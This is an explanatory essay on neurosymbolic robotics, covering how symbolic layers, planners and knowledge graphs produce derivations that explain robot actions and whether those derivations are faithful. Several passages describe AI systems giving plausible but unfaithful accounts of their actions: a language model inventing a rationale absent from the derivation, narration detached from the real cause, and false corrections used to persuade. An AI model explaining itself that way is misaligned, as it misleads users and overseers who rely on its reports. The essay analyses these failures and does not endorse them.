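# Symbolic reasoning layers and the explanation of robot decisions

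## The parts of a robot and the argument for a symbolic layer

A symbolic reasoning layer is the part of a robot's software that works with named facts and explicit rules. It sits on top of neural networks, and researchers call the combination neurosymbolic AI. Neural networks now handle most of a robot's perception and a growing share of its movement, but people cannot read their workings. Researchers add a symbolic layer for several purposes, including safety, and they often promise that a robot with one can give reasons for what it does and that a user, an engineer or a regulator can check those reasons.

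### From camera image to movement

Suppose a kitchen robot has to clear a table, and a mug on the table has some coffee left in it. The robot carries the mug to the sink, pours out the coffee and then puts the mug in the dishwasher. The robot's owner wants to know why it went to the sink.

The software of such a robot traditionally has four parts. Perception turns sensor data into a description of the robot's surroundings. A camera image of 640 by 480 pixels arrives as 921,600 numbers, three per pixel, and a neural module (a trained neural network that does one job in the robot) maps them to a short description, such as a mug at a particular position, with a confidence of 0.94. A second part keeps the state of the world, a record of where things are and what condition they are in, and updates it as new images arrive. Planning looks for a sequence of actions that leads from this state to the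 goal. Control turns each action into motor commands, which it sends many times a second, and corrects the arm as it moves.

Neural networks nearly always handle perception. They often handle part of the control as well, such as a learned skill for grasping, and some robots also use them in planning to propose steps or score possible paths.

Each layer of a network multiplies the numbers it receives by fixed weights, adds them up and passes on a new list of numbers. Training adjusted the weights until the final output was right on the examples, without labelling the values in between. One internal value may rise for mugs, for round shadows and for the colour brown, while the information that the mug contains coffee may be spread over hundreds of values. An engineer can print all the values and reproduce the output by redoing the arithmetic, but the printout will contain no line that reads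 "the mug was full".

Large robot networks can be partly read. *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found that simple linear formulas can recover facts about the robot's state and actions from a network's internal values, though success varied by model, dataset and feature. This shows that the information is present somewhere in the network, but not that it caused the arm to move. Testing that requires changing the value and watching the arm.

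### Predicates, rules and grounding

A symbolic layer works with predicates, which are named statements that are true or false of the scene, such as on(mug, table), full(mug) or open(dishwasher). Rules connect predicates. For example, if full(mug) is true, the mug may not go into the dishwasher. The planner is a program that searches for a sequence of actions. For each action, it has a list of preconditions, which are the predicates that must be true or false before the action, and a list of effects, which are the predicates that the action changes. Putting the mug in the dishwasher requires that the robot holds the mug, that the dishwasher is open and that full(mug) is false. If there is coffee in the mug, the last precondition fails, so the planner finds a longer sequence in which the robot first empties the mug at the sink, making full(mug) false. Engineers commonly write all this in a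 standard notation, the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL).

The robot can now answer the owner directly from its plan by saying that the mug was full, that a full mug may not go into the dishwasher, and that pouring it out at the sink empties it. Such a chain of facts and rules is called a derivation.

But the software also has to determine whether full(mug) is true. Grounding is this step from sensor data to the truth or probability of a predicate. Suppose a neural module outputs 0.81 for "full" and the software treats anything above 0.5 as true, but the mug is empty and only looks full because of a dark brown glaze inside. The robot still goes to the sink, and the derivation is the same as before, with every step from full(mug) onward correct.

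Grounding was the weak point of symbolic robots long before anyone asked them for explanations. *Neuro-Symbolic Robotics*, an overview of the field by Ugur, Ahmetoglu and colleagues, points out that a correct plan can still fail because its symbols are too coarse for the situation. For example, it is unclear whether full(mug) should be true or false when a spoonful is left. The overview describes two broad ways in which neural networks now help. In one, engineers fix the predicates in advance and a network learns to connect them to sensor data, which keeps the vocabulary readable but limits the robot to well-structured settings. In the other, the network finds its own symbols. One system passed images of objects through a layer of binary values while it learned to predict the effects of actions, and so arrived at categories such as "rollable" and "insertable". Such categories start out as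 binary codes, though, and a person has to look at what each one groups together before naming it.

### One network instead of four parts

Many current robots don't have these separate parts. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is one neural network that maps images and instructions to robot actions. *Foundation Models in Robotics* (2026), a review, lists the direct route from perception signals to control as one of its main advantages. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Hochedel and Lalonde, 2026) describes OpenVLA, an openly available example. Two vision networks turn the camera image into features, and a small network converts those features into input for Llama 2, a language model with seven billion parameters. Llama 2 also receives the instruction. A language model normally produces text in units called tokens, but here Llama 2 outputs seven tokens that each represent one component of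 the arm's next movement. Each token stands for one of 256 intervals of values. To represent these intervals, the developers overwrote the 256 least-used tokens in the vocabulary.

OpenVLA's output tokens stand for amounts of movement. They are discrete, so one could call them symbolic, but none of them stands for full(mug), and there is no place in the network where an engineer could write down the rule about dishwashers. A later version, OpenVLA-OFT, drops the tokens and outputs several future movements at once as plain numbers, with speedups of up to 26 times.

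*Weights or Skills?* (2026), a survey of robot learning, says that what a VLA has learned "cannot be edited, audited, or recombined after training". Engineers can still retrain a VLA on new examples, as Hochedel and Lalonde did for their own robot arm, but they cannot directly change only the rule about full mugs.

Splitting a robot's software into readable modules has drawbacks, which is why VLAs exist. *Continuous Actions from Discrete Minds* (2026) notes that in driving, errors accumulate from one module to the next, and the modules' objectives are not fully aligned. *ZimaBlue* (2026), on general-purpose robots, grants that splitting behaviour into reasoning, planning and skills makes it easier to interpret, but adds that the split often depends on a predefined library of skills and carefully engineered interfaces. Some newer systems have separate levels again. GR00T N1 couples a slow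 network for reasoning about the scene and instruction with a fast one for movement, and The Decoder's *Google Deepmind unveils Gemini Robotics 2 to power robots of all shapes* reports that Google DeepMind introduced its latest VLA together with a separate higher-level model that decides which actions to take. Both levels in such a system are neural networks, however, so the higher one is not a symbolic layer.

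A symbolic layer also would not expose everything that goes wrong in a robot. Hochedel and Lalonde had promising offline results, but their own arm behaved unstably, and their analysis pointed to factors such as coordinate frames, image preprocessing and the timing between data streams. A derivation built from predicates like full(mug) would be unlikely to include any of these.

### Programs that could answer "why"

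People wanted machines that could explain themselves before there were neural robots. Colelough and Regli (2025), in *Neuro-Symbolic AI in 2024*, count SHRDLU and MYCIN among the earliest symbolic systems, and both could answer "why" questions. SHRDLU, from around 1970, moved blocks with a simulated arm and could state the goal of a particular move. MYCIN, an expert system that Stanford researchers built in the 1970s, advised doctors on bacterial infections. When it asked for a test result, the doctor could type WHY to see the rule it was trying to apply.

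These programs could explain their decisions easily because the rules they displayed were the rules they ran. It also helped that neither program had to find out whether a symbol was true of the physical world, as a robot must. SHRDLU's blocks existed only in the computer, so the program already had the facts about them, and a doctor typed in the facts for MYCIN. According to Ugur and colleagues, robots used symbolic systems from the start of the field, but hand-coded symbols could not cope with the variety of what a robot encounters, and neural networks became the usual solution.

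Meanwhile, researchers continued to work on combining the two. *Neurosymbolic AI* (2020), by Artur d'Avila Garcez and Luís Lamb, reviews twenty years of this work and presents the combination as a response to worries about trust, interpretability and accountability in deep learning. *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, by Belle and Marcus (2026), rejects the view that scaling up neural networks is enough and calls neurosymbolic methods the most promising path, particularly where an application needs explainability. Twenty-three researchers met in November 2025 at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science seminars, to work out how to bring such systems into practical use. They chose robotics as one of three priority areas, along with healthcare and the natural sciences, according to *A Roadmap Towards Practical Applications of Neurosymbolic Learning and Reasoning*, by Thanapalasingam, ten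 Teije and van Harmelen.

### The argument and its five premises

Researchers at Bosch make the claim most directly for robots. In *Embodied Neuro-symbolic AI*, Wickramarachchi, Francis and Oltramari (2026) object that many VLAs offer few ways to express or audit what a robot must not do. They propose that neural perception should output predicates with a confidence attached, and that a planner should check every action against explicit constraints before the robot acts. They write that this would let people audit the robot's behaviour and allow its compliance to be checked by machine. They support the proposal with a worked example of a robot that fastens screws, but report no experiment.

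As a case for explanation, the proposal needs five things to be true:

1. The symbolic layer yields a readable derivation of the action.
2. That derivation caused the action.
3. The symbols in it mean what they say and are true of the scene.
4. People who read the derivation understand the robot better, and act better as a result.
5. The derivation gives regulators and accident investigators what they need.

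A robot can satisfy some of these and fail others. If a language model watched the kitchen robot and wrote a fluent account afterwards, the owner could read the account, but it would have played no part in the decision. In the case of the mug with the dark glaze, the derivation is readable and did cause the trip to the sink, but it is false. A derivation can also be entirely true but two hundred lines long, in which case the owner will probably stop reading.

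The people who want explanations also do not all need the same premises. An engineer can learn a lot from a derivation with a false premise. If it contains full(mug) and the mug in front of her is empty, she knows the fault lies in perception. An investigator who arrives a week later can't check the mug, so the derivation is much less useful to him unless the robot also stored the images.

*Neuro-Symbolic Strong-AI Robots with Closed Knowledge Assumption* (2026) links every state of the neural network to a term in a formal logic, so that the robot can trace its action back to, say, a "Danger" concept that its sensors triggered. Such links would solve much of the explanation problem, but training does not supply them, and a network with billions of weights has an enormous number of states to label. *Neuro-Symbolic Manipulation Understanding with Enriched Semantic Event Chains* (2026) is more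 modest. Its explanation module selects the symbolic facts that most strongly supported the chosen action and can put them into a sentence template. The paper holds that this keeps the explanation faithful to the system's internal reasoning, which here refers to the symbolic part.

The clearest statement of this restriction comes from people who favour the approach. In *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026) report the views of a working group at a workshop of the CNRS, the French national research organisation. They accept that a neurosymbolic system is typically interpretable by design, on two conditions: the symbolic reasoning must stay within bounds, and the symbols must mean the same thing in both halves of the system. The second condition can fail unnoticed, because a network can learn symbols that lead to the right decisions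 but don't have the intended meaning (a reasoning shortcut). Even when both conditions hold, they write, symbolic explanations "do not by themselves explain how the neural component produced its symbols". In the kitchen example, the symbolic layer explains why the robot took a full mug to the sink, but not why the network classified the mug as full.

Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Agents for Regulated Process Automation*, describe the same limit for auditors of language models used in quality management for drug manufacturing. An auditor there wants to know why a step happened when it did, what evidence led to the judgment, and whether the system kept to the formal constraints. The auditor can use the symbolic record to explain the timing and a log of checks to verify the constraints. For the evidence, the auditor depends on the neural part, whose written rationale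 may not match what it computed. The healthcare group at Dagstuhl similarly said that symbolic steps make it easier to follow one run of a system, but do not automatically make it easier to trace how training produced the system, and do not guarantee that the system is trustworthy.

### How often researchers study explanation

The literature often promises explanations, but Rombach and colleagues write that explainability appears in only 28% of neurosymbolic publications, citing Colelough and Regli's review. The review supports a narrower claim, that 44 of the 158 papers it kept fall under "explainability and trustworthiness". Colelough and Regli started with 1,428 search results for the years 2020 to 2024 and removed duplicates and unsuitable papers, which left 392. They then dropped 225 for which they found no public code, and nine more after a full reading. The abstract gives the final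 total as 167, which is the count before the last cut.

The 28% is therefore a share of papers with public code, and the category covers more than explanation, including a method for keeping automatic summaries factually accurate. The share is much lower in the review's table of search results, where the same heading accounts for 99 of the 1,428 entries, about 7%. The most relevant figure here is probably the number of papers that cover both explainability and logical reasoning, since a symbolic layer that explains a robot's actions needs both. Colelough and Regli found nine, just under 6% of the 158.

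The explainability work that the review discusses deals with tasks such as summarising conversations, grading short answers and understanding cartoon captions, and none of it measures robotics. The tests in common use do not measure this either. The Dagstuhl participants complained that their field still relies on synthetic problems such as adding handwritten digits, and they included an assessment of interpretability among the measures they planned to develop.

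## How a symbolic layer turns a decision into an explanation

The argument for a symbolic layer rests on the premise that the layer yields a readable derivation of the robot's action. Wickramarachchi and colleagues illustrate their proposal with a factory robot that has to drive a screw into a threaded hole. They report no experiment with it, but they write out its facts and rules, so a reader can test the premise by working out which questions the robot could answer and where the answers would come from.

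### Fastening one screw

The robot has cameras on its wrist and overhead, and a wrist sensor for force and torque (twisting force). A vision-language model, a neural network that processes images together with text, identifies the objects and estimates their properties. Other facts come from the product's design data. The software stores all these facts in a knowledge graph, a collection of statements that each link a thing to a property or to another thing, along with the source and confidence of each statement.

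| Fact | Source | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| screw_12 is a screw | vision-language model | 0.93 |
| screw_12 has thread size M3 | vision-language model | 0.70 |
| screw_12 is 10 mm long | vision-language model | 0.65 |
| hole_A is a threaded hole | vision-language model | 0.88 |
| hole_A has thread size M3 | design data | 1.00 |
| hole_A is in Al6061, an aluminium alloy | design data | 1.00 |
| tool_1 is a screwdriver | vision-language model | 0.91 |
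| tool_1 is of the Phillips type | vision-language model | 0.82 |

The rules are short. An M3 screw fits an M3 hole. An M3 screw with a Phillips head needs a Phillips screwdriver. The robot may tighten a screw only if the threads match. A table lists the maximum torque for each combination of thread size and material, such as 0.6 newton metres (Nm) for M3 in Al6061. The last rule limits how fast the torque may rise as the screw turns, because a steep rise is a sign of cross-threading, where the screw goes in at an angle and cuts across the thread.

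An operator or the factory's production software sets the goal, fastened(screw_12, hole_A). The planner checks the knowledge graph to find out whether the screw fits the hole, which tool it needs and how much torque the hole can take. It then produces five steps: pick up the screw, align it with the hole, insert it, tighten it and verify the torque. The software checks every step against the rules before sending it to the controller, and the 0.6 Nm limit applies throughout the tightening step.

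These facts and rules are enough to derive the fourth step. In the tree below, each line follows from the lines indented under it.

```
tighten screw_12, up to 0.6 Nm
├── goal: screw_12 fastened in hole_A       [operator or factory software]
├── screw_12 is in hole_A                   [result of step 3]
├── the threads match
│   ├── screw_12 has thread size M3         [vision-language model, 0.70]
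│   └── hole_A has thread size M3           [design data, 1.00]
├── the tool is right
│   ├── screw_12 has a Phillips head        [no source]
│   └── tool_1 is a Phillips screwdriver    [vision-language model, 0.82]
└── the torque limit is 0.6 Nm
    ├── hole_A has thread size M3           [design data, 1.00]
    └── hole_A is in Al6061                 [design data, 1.00]
```

One line of the derivation has no source, because the tool rule applies to screws with a Phillips head and no fact in the example gives the head type of screw_12. The planner's query returns a Phillips screwdriver anyway. This is a small omission in an illustration, but a working system would need to get the fact from somewhere. Engineers like derivations because anyone who writes out the tree will notice such a gap, whereas nobody could find a missing head type among the weights of a neural network.

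The tree also shows which claims depend on the cameras and which don't. The torque limit depends only on design data, so it holds even if the vision-language model misjudges the screw, as long as the part on the bench is the one in the records. The thread match depends on a reading with a confidence of 0.70, and the tree as a whole is less certain than that because the uncertainties compound.

### Four questions about the screw

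The simplest way to turn the tree into language is with templates, which are fixed sentences with gaps for names and values. Different questions need different parts of the tree.

If the operator asks "Why are you tightening now?", the program fills in a template with the goal and the conditions directly under the action: "I am tightening screw_12 because the goal is to fasten it in hole_A, it is in the hole, and both threads are M3." She can then ask about any of these conditions, and the program answers from one level down: "I took the screw's thread size to be M3 because the vision-language model reported M3 with confidence 0.70."

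An operator who asks "Why not 0.8 Nm?" wants a contrastive explanation, which is the reason the robot did one thing rather than another. The program adds the alternative to the plan, looks for the rule that blocks it, and answers, "I may not use 0.8 Nm because the limit for an M3 thread in Al6061 is 0.6 Nm." If she then asks why the limit is 0.6 Nm, the program can't answer, because the table contains only the number. Whoever entered it presumably had reasons, but they are not in the knowledge graph.

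Answering "What would have to change?" requires a search for the smallest change of facts that reverses the result. For the robot to use 0.8 Nm, the hole would need a different thread size or material, or someone would have to amend the table. It is often more useful to ask what would stop the robot from tightening the screw at all. Changing a single fact is enough, and the explanation would be "I would not tighten screw_12 if its thread size were not M3." The confidence in that fact is only 0.70, so an engineer can see where a better sensor would make the robot more reliable. The design also allows the planner to reject facts with low confidence, although the example sets no threshold. With a threshold of 0.75, the robot would not have tightened this screw, and the smallest change that reversed that decision would have been a clearer view of the screw.

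The table can also change. Wickramarachchi and colleagues describe how repeated cross-threading could lead the system to propose lowering the limit from 0.60 to 0.55 Nm, subject to an expert's review. Once the limit was lowered, the same question about the same screw would get a different answer, so anyone reviewing an old decision needs the table as it stood at the time.

If the robot stops halfway through the tightening, it can explain why by naming the check that failed: "I stopped because the torque rose faster than the limit allows." It then reverses the screw, realigns it and tries again, and if that fails, it calls for help. But the failed check doesn't establish the physical cause. The rule treats a steep rise in torque as cross-threading, although a metal chip in the hole might produce the same rise. To name a cause, the robot has to reason backwards from what it observed to what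 could have caused it. *Mixed Logical and Probabilistic Reasoning for Planning and Explanation Generation in Robotics* (2015) describes a robot waiter that does this. When an action has an unexpected outcome, the program looks for an event outside the robot's control that would explain it, such as somebody moving a dish.

### Planning languages, logic programs, ontologies and behaviour trees

The Bosch design could run on several kinds of symbolic software, and some questions are easier to answer with one kind than with another.

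In a planning language such as PDDL, preconditions and effects link the steps of a plan. Aligning the screw makes it possible to insert it, which in turn makes it possible to tighten it. To answer "Why did you align the screw?", the program only has to find the later step that needed the alignment. "Why not" questions take more work because the planner normally returns only the plan it found, without reasons against the alternatives. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) therefore treats such a question as an additional constraint on the planning problem. If the operator asks why the robot didn't use a different screwdriver, the planner searches again for a plan that uses that screwdriver. It either finds no plan or finds one that the operator can compare with the original.

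In answer set programming, a solver computes a consistent set of conclusions, the answer set, from facts and rules. The method distinguishes between a statement that the robot believes to be false and one that it merely has no reason to believe, and a new fact can overturn an earlier conclusion. Both properties help a robot that knows only part of its surroundings. In *Axiom Learning and Belief Tracing for Transparent Decision Making in Robotics*, Mota and Sridharan (2020) used answer set programming on a Baxter, a two-armed robot that rearranged blocks, fruit and toys on a table and answered questions about what it had done.

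Their program explains a belief by working backwards. It finds the rules whose conclusion is that belief and keeps those whose conditions are in the answer set. It repeats this for each condition until it reaches statements that no further rule supports, such as observations. The result is a proof tree like the one for the screw.

To explain an action, the program looks ahead in the plan. If the robot picked up a blue block and then an orange one, the program looks for a rule that would have prevented it from picking up the orange block first. It finds that the robot can't pick up an object that lies under another object, checks that the orange block was under the blue one before the first action but not afterwards, and reports this as the reason. To explain why the robot did not take an action, the program looks for a rule that forbade it. Asked why it had not put the blue block on a tennis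 ball, the robot answered that the ball had an irregular surface. Sometimes the reason is only that the action would not have served the goal, as when the robot left a toy pig alone.

Mota and Sridharan tested the robot's answers on 20 arrangements of real objects. They gave it five goals for each arrangement and asked four questions about each plan, for a total of 400 questions, and asked the same number in simulation. They compared the statements in each answer with a list of expected statements they had compiled partly by hand. When the robot had all its rules, it gave at least 94% of the expected statements for every type of question, and at least 94% of the statements it gave belonged in the answer. Errors were rare, and most were unnecessary statements.

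The scores were much lower when the robot worked without the rules it had learned from experience. On the real scenes, its answers to "why" questions then contained only 65% of the expected statements. Without the learned rules, 55% of its plans were also incorrect, compared with none when it used them. A missing rule can therefore harm both the robot's behaviour and its explanations. In one case, the robot had put a white block on a green can but could not explain why it believed the block was there, because it had not yet learned that putting one object on another causes the first to be on the second.

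This system also records any high-probability observation as true, even though the robot misjudged the spatial relations between objects about 15% of the time. An explanation such as "I observed the green can on the white block" therefore doesn't show how uncertain the observation was. The Bosch format is better in this respect because it keeps the confidence next to the fact.

An ontology is a formal vocabulary of classes and relations, such as a screw being a kind of fastener, and a knowledge graph applies this vocabulary to particular things. A layer built from them suits questions about which rules apply to an object and which of those rules the robot has broken. De Gasperis, Facchini and Rehman, in *Ontology-Guided Multi-Modal Perception for Trusted and Explainable Robotic Action*, built such a layer for robot navigation and ran it on recorded images. A neural network divides each image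 into regions such as walls, pedestrians and restricted zones. The software then converts these regions into statements and checks them against a set of constraints. When a check fails, the explanation consists of the constraint and the statements that violated it. The software also computes the smallest change to the statements that would satisfy the constraints, and a template puts the explanation and this change into a sentence.

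The sample explanation in De Gasperis and colleagues' paper shows how a "smallest change" can go wrong. A robot has entered a restricted zone at 1.28 metres per second, and the explanation is that slowing to 0.5 would satisfy the constraint. But another rule in the paper counts any presence in a restricted zone as a violation, so the slower robot would still break the rules. A suggested change is only good advice if it satisfies all the constraints together. Explaining violations also did not prevent them in this case. Using the zone information to steer the robot's planned paths further from danger increased the smallest distance by about 15%, but the violation rate was 11.8% with and without this steering.

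Many robots run on behaviour trees, which organise tasks into branches. The control software works through the branches, and each node reports whether it has succeeded, failed or is still running. The robot can give a simple answer to "why are you doing this?" by citing the branch above the current task, and to "why did you stop?" by citing the node that failed. *Ontological grounding for sound and natural robot explanations via large language models*, by Olivares-Alarcos, Ahsan and colleagues (2026), describes two ways of producing fuller explanations from these trees. Han and colleagues rearranged them into a goal, subgoals, steps and single actions, and used templates to answer questions from this structure. Love and colleagues produced causal and counterfactual answers to contrastive questions. However, an engineer can build a behaviour tree in which tightening follows insertion without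 recording the reason for that order.

### Choosing what to leave out

The tree for the screw is only a dozen lines long because it covers one step of a very simple plan. Derivations for longer tasks can be much longer. Olivares-Alarcos and colleagues had a robot and a person inspect trays of twelve metal cases for solid-state drives. They recorded 18 runs and used an ontology to compare every pair of runs by cost, duration and number of tasks. At the highest level of detail, each comparison averaged 1,789 words, which they estimate would take a person twelve minutes to listen to. The text was sound, in that it contained only statements from the knowledge base and connecting words, but few people would listen to all of it.

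Olivares-Alarcos and colleagues cite Tim Miller's review of research in philosophy and psychology, which found that people explaining something normally give only a few of the causes they know of and choose them to fit the question. So a program has to select causes too, and it can start with the question.

*Exploring Plan Space through Conversation*, by Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues (2026), shows how to do this for plans that cannot achieve everything the user wants. Suppose a parent hopes to go shopping, cook dinner and take the children to a match, but dinner and the match are both in the evening. The program looks for conflicts, which are sets of goals that no plan can achieve together, though a plan could achieve the rest if any one were dropped. The only conflict here is between dinner and the match. The program also computes corrections, which are minimal sets of goals that the parent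 could give up to make the rest possible. The two corrections here are giving up dinner and giving up the match.

The conflicts are the answers to "why not" and "what if" questions, and the corrections are the answers to "how" questions. If the current plan includes the match and the parent asks why there is no time for dinner, the answer is the match. If the parent asks how to make time for dinner, the answer is to skip the match.

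This works well with three goals, but the number of conflicts can grow exponentially as goals are added. Fouilhé and colleagues tested their system on an afternoon with 19 goals, which had 224 conflicts and 313 corrections. To answer a "why not" question, the program considers only conflicts among the goals in the current plan and the goal the user asked about. It then discards any conflict that contains a smaller one. Several may remain, and any of them would be a correct answer.

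Programs often choose the shortest explanation, but it can be useless if it tells people what they already know. The operator who asks about the 0.8 Nm torque may know that the hole is M3 and want to hear about the material, or she may know the material and want to hear about the hole. To choose between these explanations, the program needs some idea of what she believes.

### Correcting the listener's model

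A person's mental model of a robot is their beliefs about how it works, which they use to predict what it will do. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) argues that a plan needs explaining when it is the best one according to the robot's model but not the person's. The paper defines an explanation as a set of corrections to the person's model, ideally the smallest set that makes the robot's plan the best one according to that model.

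One example is the Fetch, a mobile robot with one arm, which has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it moves, or it may topple over. To take a block to another place, the robot plans to pick up the block, tuck in its arm, move and put the block down. A person who doesn't know about the danger expects it to pick up the block, move and put it down, and wonders why it tucks in its arm. A full account of the robot's model would include three facts the person doesn't know: moving requires a tucked arm, moving requires a lowered torso, and tucking in the arm also lowers the torso. But the first is enough, because once the person knows that the arm must be tucked in, the four-step plan is the shortest one that works.

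In symbols, let π be the robot's plan, M_H the person's model and M_R the robot's. The program looks for a corrected model M that satisfies

cost(π, M) = cost of the cheapest plan in M

and that differs from M_H in as few places as possible. Each correction must agree with M_R. Without this last condition the program could also persuade people with false corrections, as Chakraborti and colleagues point out. The search starts from the person's model and tries out single corrections, then pairs and so on, and after each attempt it checks whether π has become the cheapest plan.

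The smallest explanation can stop working when the person learns more. If the person later finds out that the torso must be lowered too, but not that tucking in the arm lowers it, the plan will seem to lack a step. Chakraborti and colleagues therefore define a longer kind of explanation that remains valid whatever else the person learns about the robot's model. For the Fetch, it has two parts: moving requires a lowered torso, and tucking in the arm lowers it.

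Model reconciliation can give two people different explanations of the same decision, which a plain derivation cannot do. If the operator in the screw example believes the part is steel, the program should tell her it is aluminium. If she knows the material but expects a higher limit for it, the program should show her the table entry. Both facts are in the tree, and the program selects the one she is missing.

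This method shortens explanations more for some problems than for others. Chakraborti and colleagues tested it on standard planning problems, creating the "human" models by randomly deleting preconditions and effects. In two of the three domains, the models had ten differences, and the smallest explanation needed only one to three of them. In the third, the models had five differences and the smallest explanation needed four or five, so the method barely shortened the explanation. The search was also slow, taking 18 seconds for one problem with three differences and nearly two hours with ten.

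The bigger difficulty is that the program needs the person's model. Chakraborti and colleagues assume that this model is available in PDDL and that the person can find the best plan in it as well as the planner can. They acknowledge that a real robot would have to learn the model. There can also be more than one smallest set of corrections. The survey *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) reports that people value some corrections more than others even when they are equivalent in theory. Despite these difficulties, the book *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) still defines an explanation as an update to the person's model that makes the robot's plan optimal in it.

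*Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* accepts that the user and the robot may have different models but doesn't require the program to know the user's. The program learns what the user finds strange from her questions. This seems more practical for a robot that meets new people every day, but it relies on people asking good questions. In a pilot study by Fouilhé and colleagues, lay users often struggled to think of questions and kept to a narrow range. Their system now suggests questions, and users in the main study took 61.7% of theirs from these suggestions. A practical robot would probably combine the two approaches, starting with a rough guess at what most people get wrong and letting users ask about the rest.

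### Rewriting the derivation with a language model

Templates are reliable but stiff, and an engineer has to write one for every type of question. A language model can accept questions in the user's own words, summarise a long derivation and simplify an explanation when asked. Many recent systems therefore have a symbolic program compute the answer and a language model put it into prose.

A language model can make these explanations much shorter. Olivares-Alarcos and colleagues gave their comparisons to an openly available model with 20 billion parameters and told it to make them shorter and simpler while keeping the meaning. The longest type of comparison went from an average of 1,789 words to 132, which takes less than a minute to listen to. The model failed badly on one comparison, turning its 4,876 words into 941 words of bullet points that were harder to read than the original by a standard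 readability score.

It is less clear whether the short versions are still correct. Olivares-Alarcos and colleagues tested this by counting the words in both texts, leaving out very common ones, and calculating how similar the counts were. The average similarity was between 0.71 and 0.87, depending on the level of detail, which they take as evidence that the meaning was preserved. But this measure ignores word order, so the score would be the same if the language model wrote that plan Y was better than plan X instead of the reverse.

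The paper's example shows smaller changes. In the original text, one plan is typical and the other atypical. When a user asks for a shorter version, the language model calls plan X typical and no longer classifies plan Y. The model also writes that the plans took 28.20 and 40.35 "time units", a phrase that is not in the original. Neither change does harm here, but a lost exception or an invented unit could matter a great deal in a safety report.

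Additions that sound sensible are probably harder to notice than omissions. For the screw, a language model might write, "I am limiting the torque to 0.6 Nm so that I don't strip the soft aluminium thread." Most people would prefer this to the template because it gives a purpose, which may even be correct. But the derivation contains only a thread size, a material and a number from a table. The language model would have supplied the purpose from its general knowledge, and the operator could not tell that it didn't come from the derivation, as the torque limit did.

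Errors can also occur when the language model translates the user's question into a formal query. Fouilhé and colleagues checked 100 questions from their study by hand and found that the system had classified 91 correctly. Some of the errors were unnecessary requests for clarification. In others, the system mistook a new question for a follow-up and passed it to the language model that writes the answers without running the symbolic program. The user then gets a fluent reply that is not based on a new derivation. Fouilhé and colleagues did not measure whether the written answers were correct.

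Their main study compared this system with templates. The 66 participants who used the language model found it more helpful than the other 65 found the templates, and they asked half as many questions. But the language model group's plans were not significantly better, averaging 20.8 points out of a possible 27, against 20.5 for the template group.

When a language model translates a whole task into PDDL, it can misstate the task, and the planner can then produce a valid plan for the wrong problem. In *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans*, Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to write such translations and to check and repair them. It succeeded in 70.8% of cases on a standard set of planning problems, but in only 66.3% of cases did it both succeed and stay faithful to the instruction. In the 4.5% of cases where it succeeded without being faithful, the derivation would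 be valid but would explain a plan for a different task. *FOL-Proof* (2026) proposes checking translations from English into logic by deriving a sentence's possible meanings through a separate linguistic analysis and comparing the language model's formula with them.

A simpler precaution for explanations is to keep the derivation. De Gasperis and colleagues store each explanation with the statements that support it and the marked-up image. If a robot does this and a language model writes the prose, an engineer can check each claim in the text against the stored derivation. For the sentence about the screw, she would find the 0.6 Nm and the aluminium in the derivation, but not the stripped thread.

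## Does the explanation report what caused the action?

An engineer who finds the 0.6 Nm limit in the stored derivation knows that the robot's sentence matches the derivation, but not yet that the derivation determined what the robot did. The software might have produced the derivation only for the log while a neural network moved the arm on some other basis. The second premise of the argument for a symbolic layer, that the derivation caused the action, rules this out.

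### Faithful, plausible and true

A faithful explanation gives the actual cause of the decision. A plausible explanation is one that people find convincing, and a true explanation describes the world correctly. The kitchen robot's explanations can have any of these properties without the others.

For the empty mug with the dark glaze, "the mug was full" is a faithful but false explanation. Now suppose a single neural network controls the robot and learned from demonstrations in which people took every mug to the sink. When a mug happens to contain coffee, a language model adds that the robot went to the sink because the mug was full. This sounds plausible to the owner, and the mug was full, but the robot would have gone to the sink anyway. A faithful explanation can also sound absurd, for example if the network has learned to take mugs to the sink when their handles point left.

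*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes faithful reasoning, which reflects what caused the action, from functional reasoning, which improves performance. Developers often justify the use of written reasoning by showing that a robot performs better with it. That is evidence that the reasoning is functional, but the robot's actions may still depend on factors that the text leaves out.

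### Changing the reason and watching the robot

Researchers can test an explanation's faithfulness by changing the stated reason and leaving everything else as it was. If they set full(mug) to false, the kitchen robot should put the mug straight into the dishwasher. The action has to change in the way the explanation implies, so dropping the mug would not pass the test.

In the second half of the test, researchers hold every symbol fixed and change the rest of the input. A new tablecloth, for example, should make no difference to the robot's action. If the action changes, the camera image affects it by a route that the explanation omits. The full set of symbols has to stay fixed, not just those in the explanation, because a short explanation leaves most of them out. "The mug was full" can remain true while the robot acts differently because somebody has blocked the way to the sink.

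Foutter and colleagues write this condition for driving models that reason in several steps. For a single set of symbols s, an input o and an action a, it comes down to

P(a | do(s), o) = P(a | s)

where do(s) means that an experimenter has set the symbols. The input o appears only on the left, so once the symbols are set, the input can make no further difference to the action. In their example, overwriting "lane keeping" with "turn right" must produce a right turn, and the camera images must have no other way of keeping the car in its lane.

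Checking whether the explanation and the action agree is much easier because it requires no intervention. Foutter and colleagues show that such agreement is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. A network can generate the text and the action separately from the same image, and the two will usually match.

### Layers that decide, check or narrate

A deciding layer passes the intervention test by construction, because the planner's only input is its symbols. In the Bosch example, changing the hole's material in the knowledge graph changes the torque limit, but repainting the workbench doesn't affect the plan unless it changes the graph. CW-Net, a self-driving system that routes its decisions through human-named concepts, is designed to have the same property, but this requires that the concepts' values carry no information beyond what their names express.

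The guarantee covers only the symbolic layer's own step, not the grounding or what happens after the planner issues the command to tighten. If a learned controller also receives the camera images, it may tilt the screwdriver because of a reflection that appears nowhere in the derivation.

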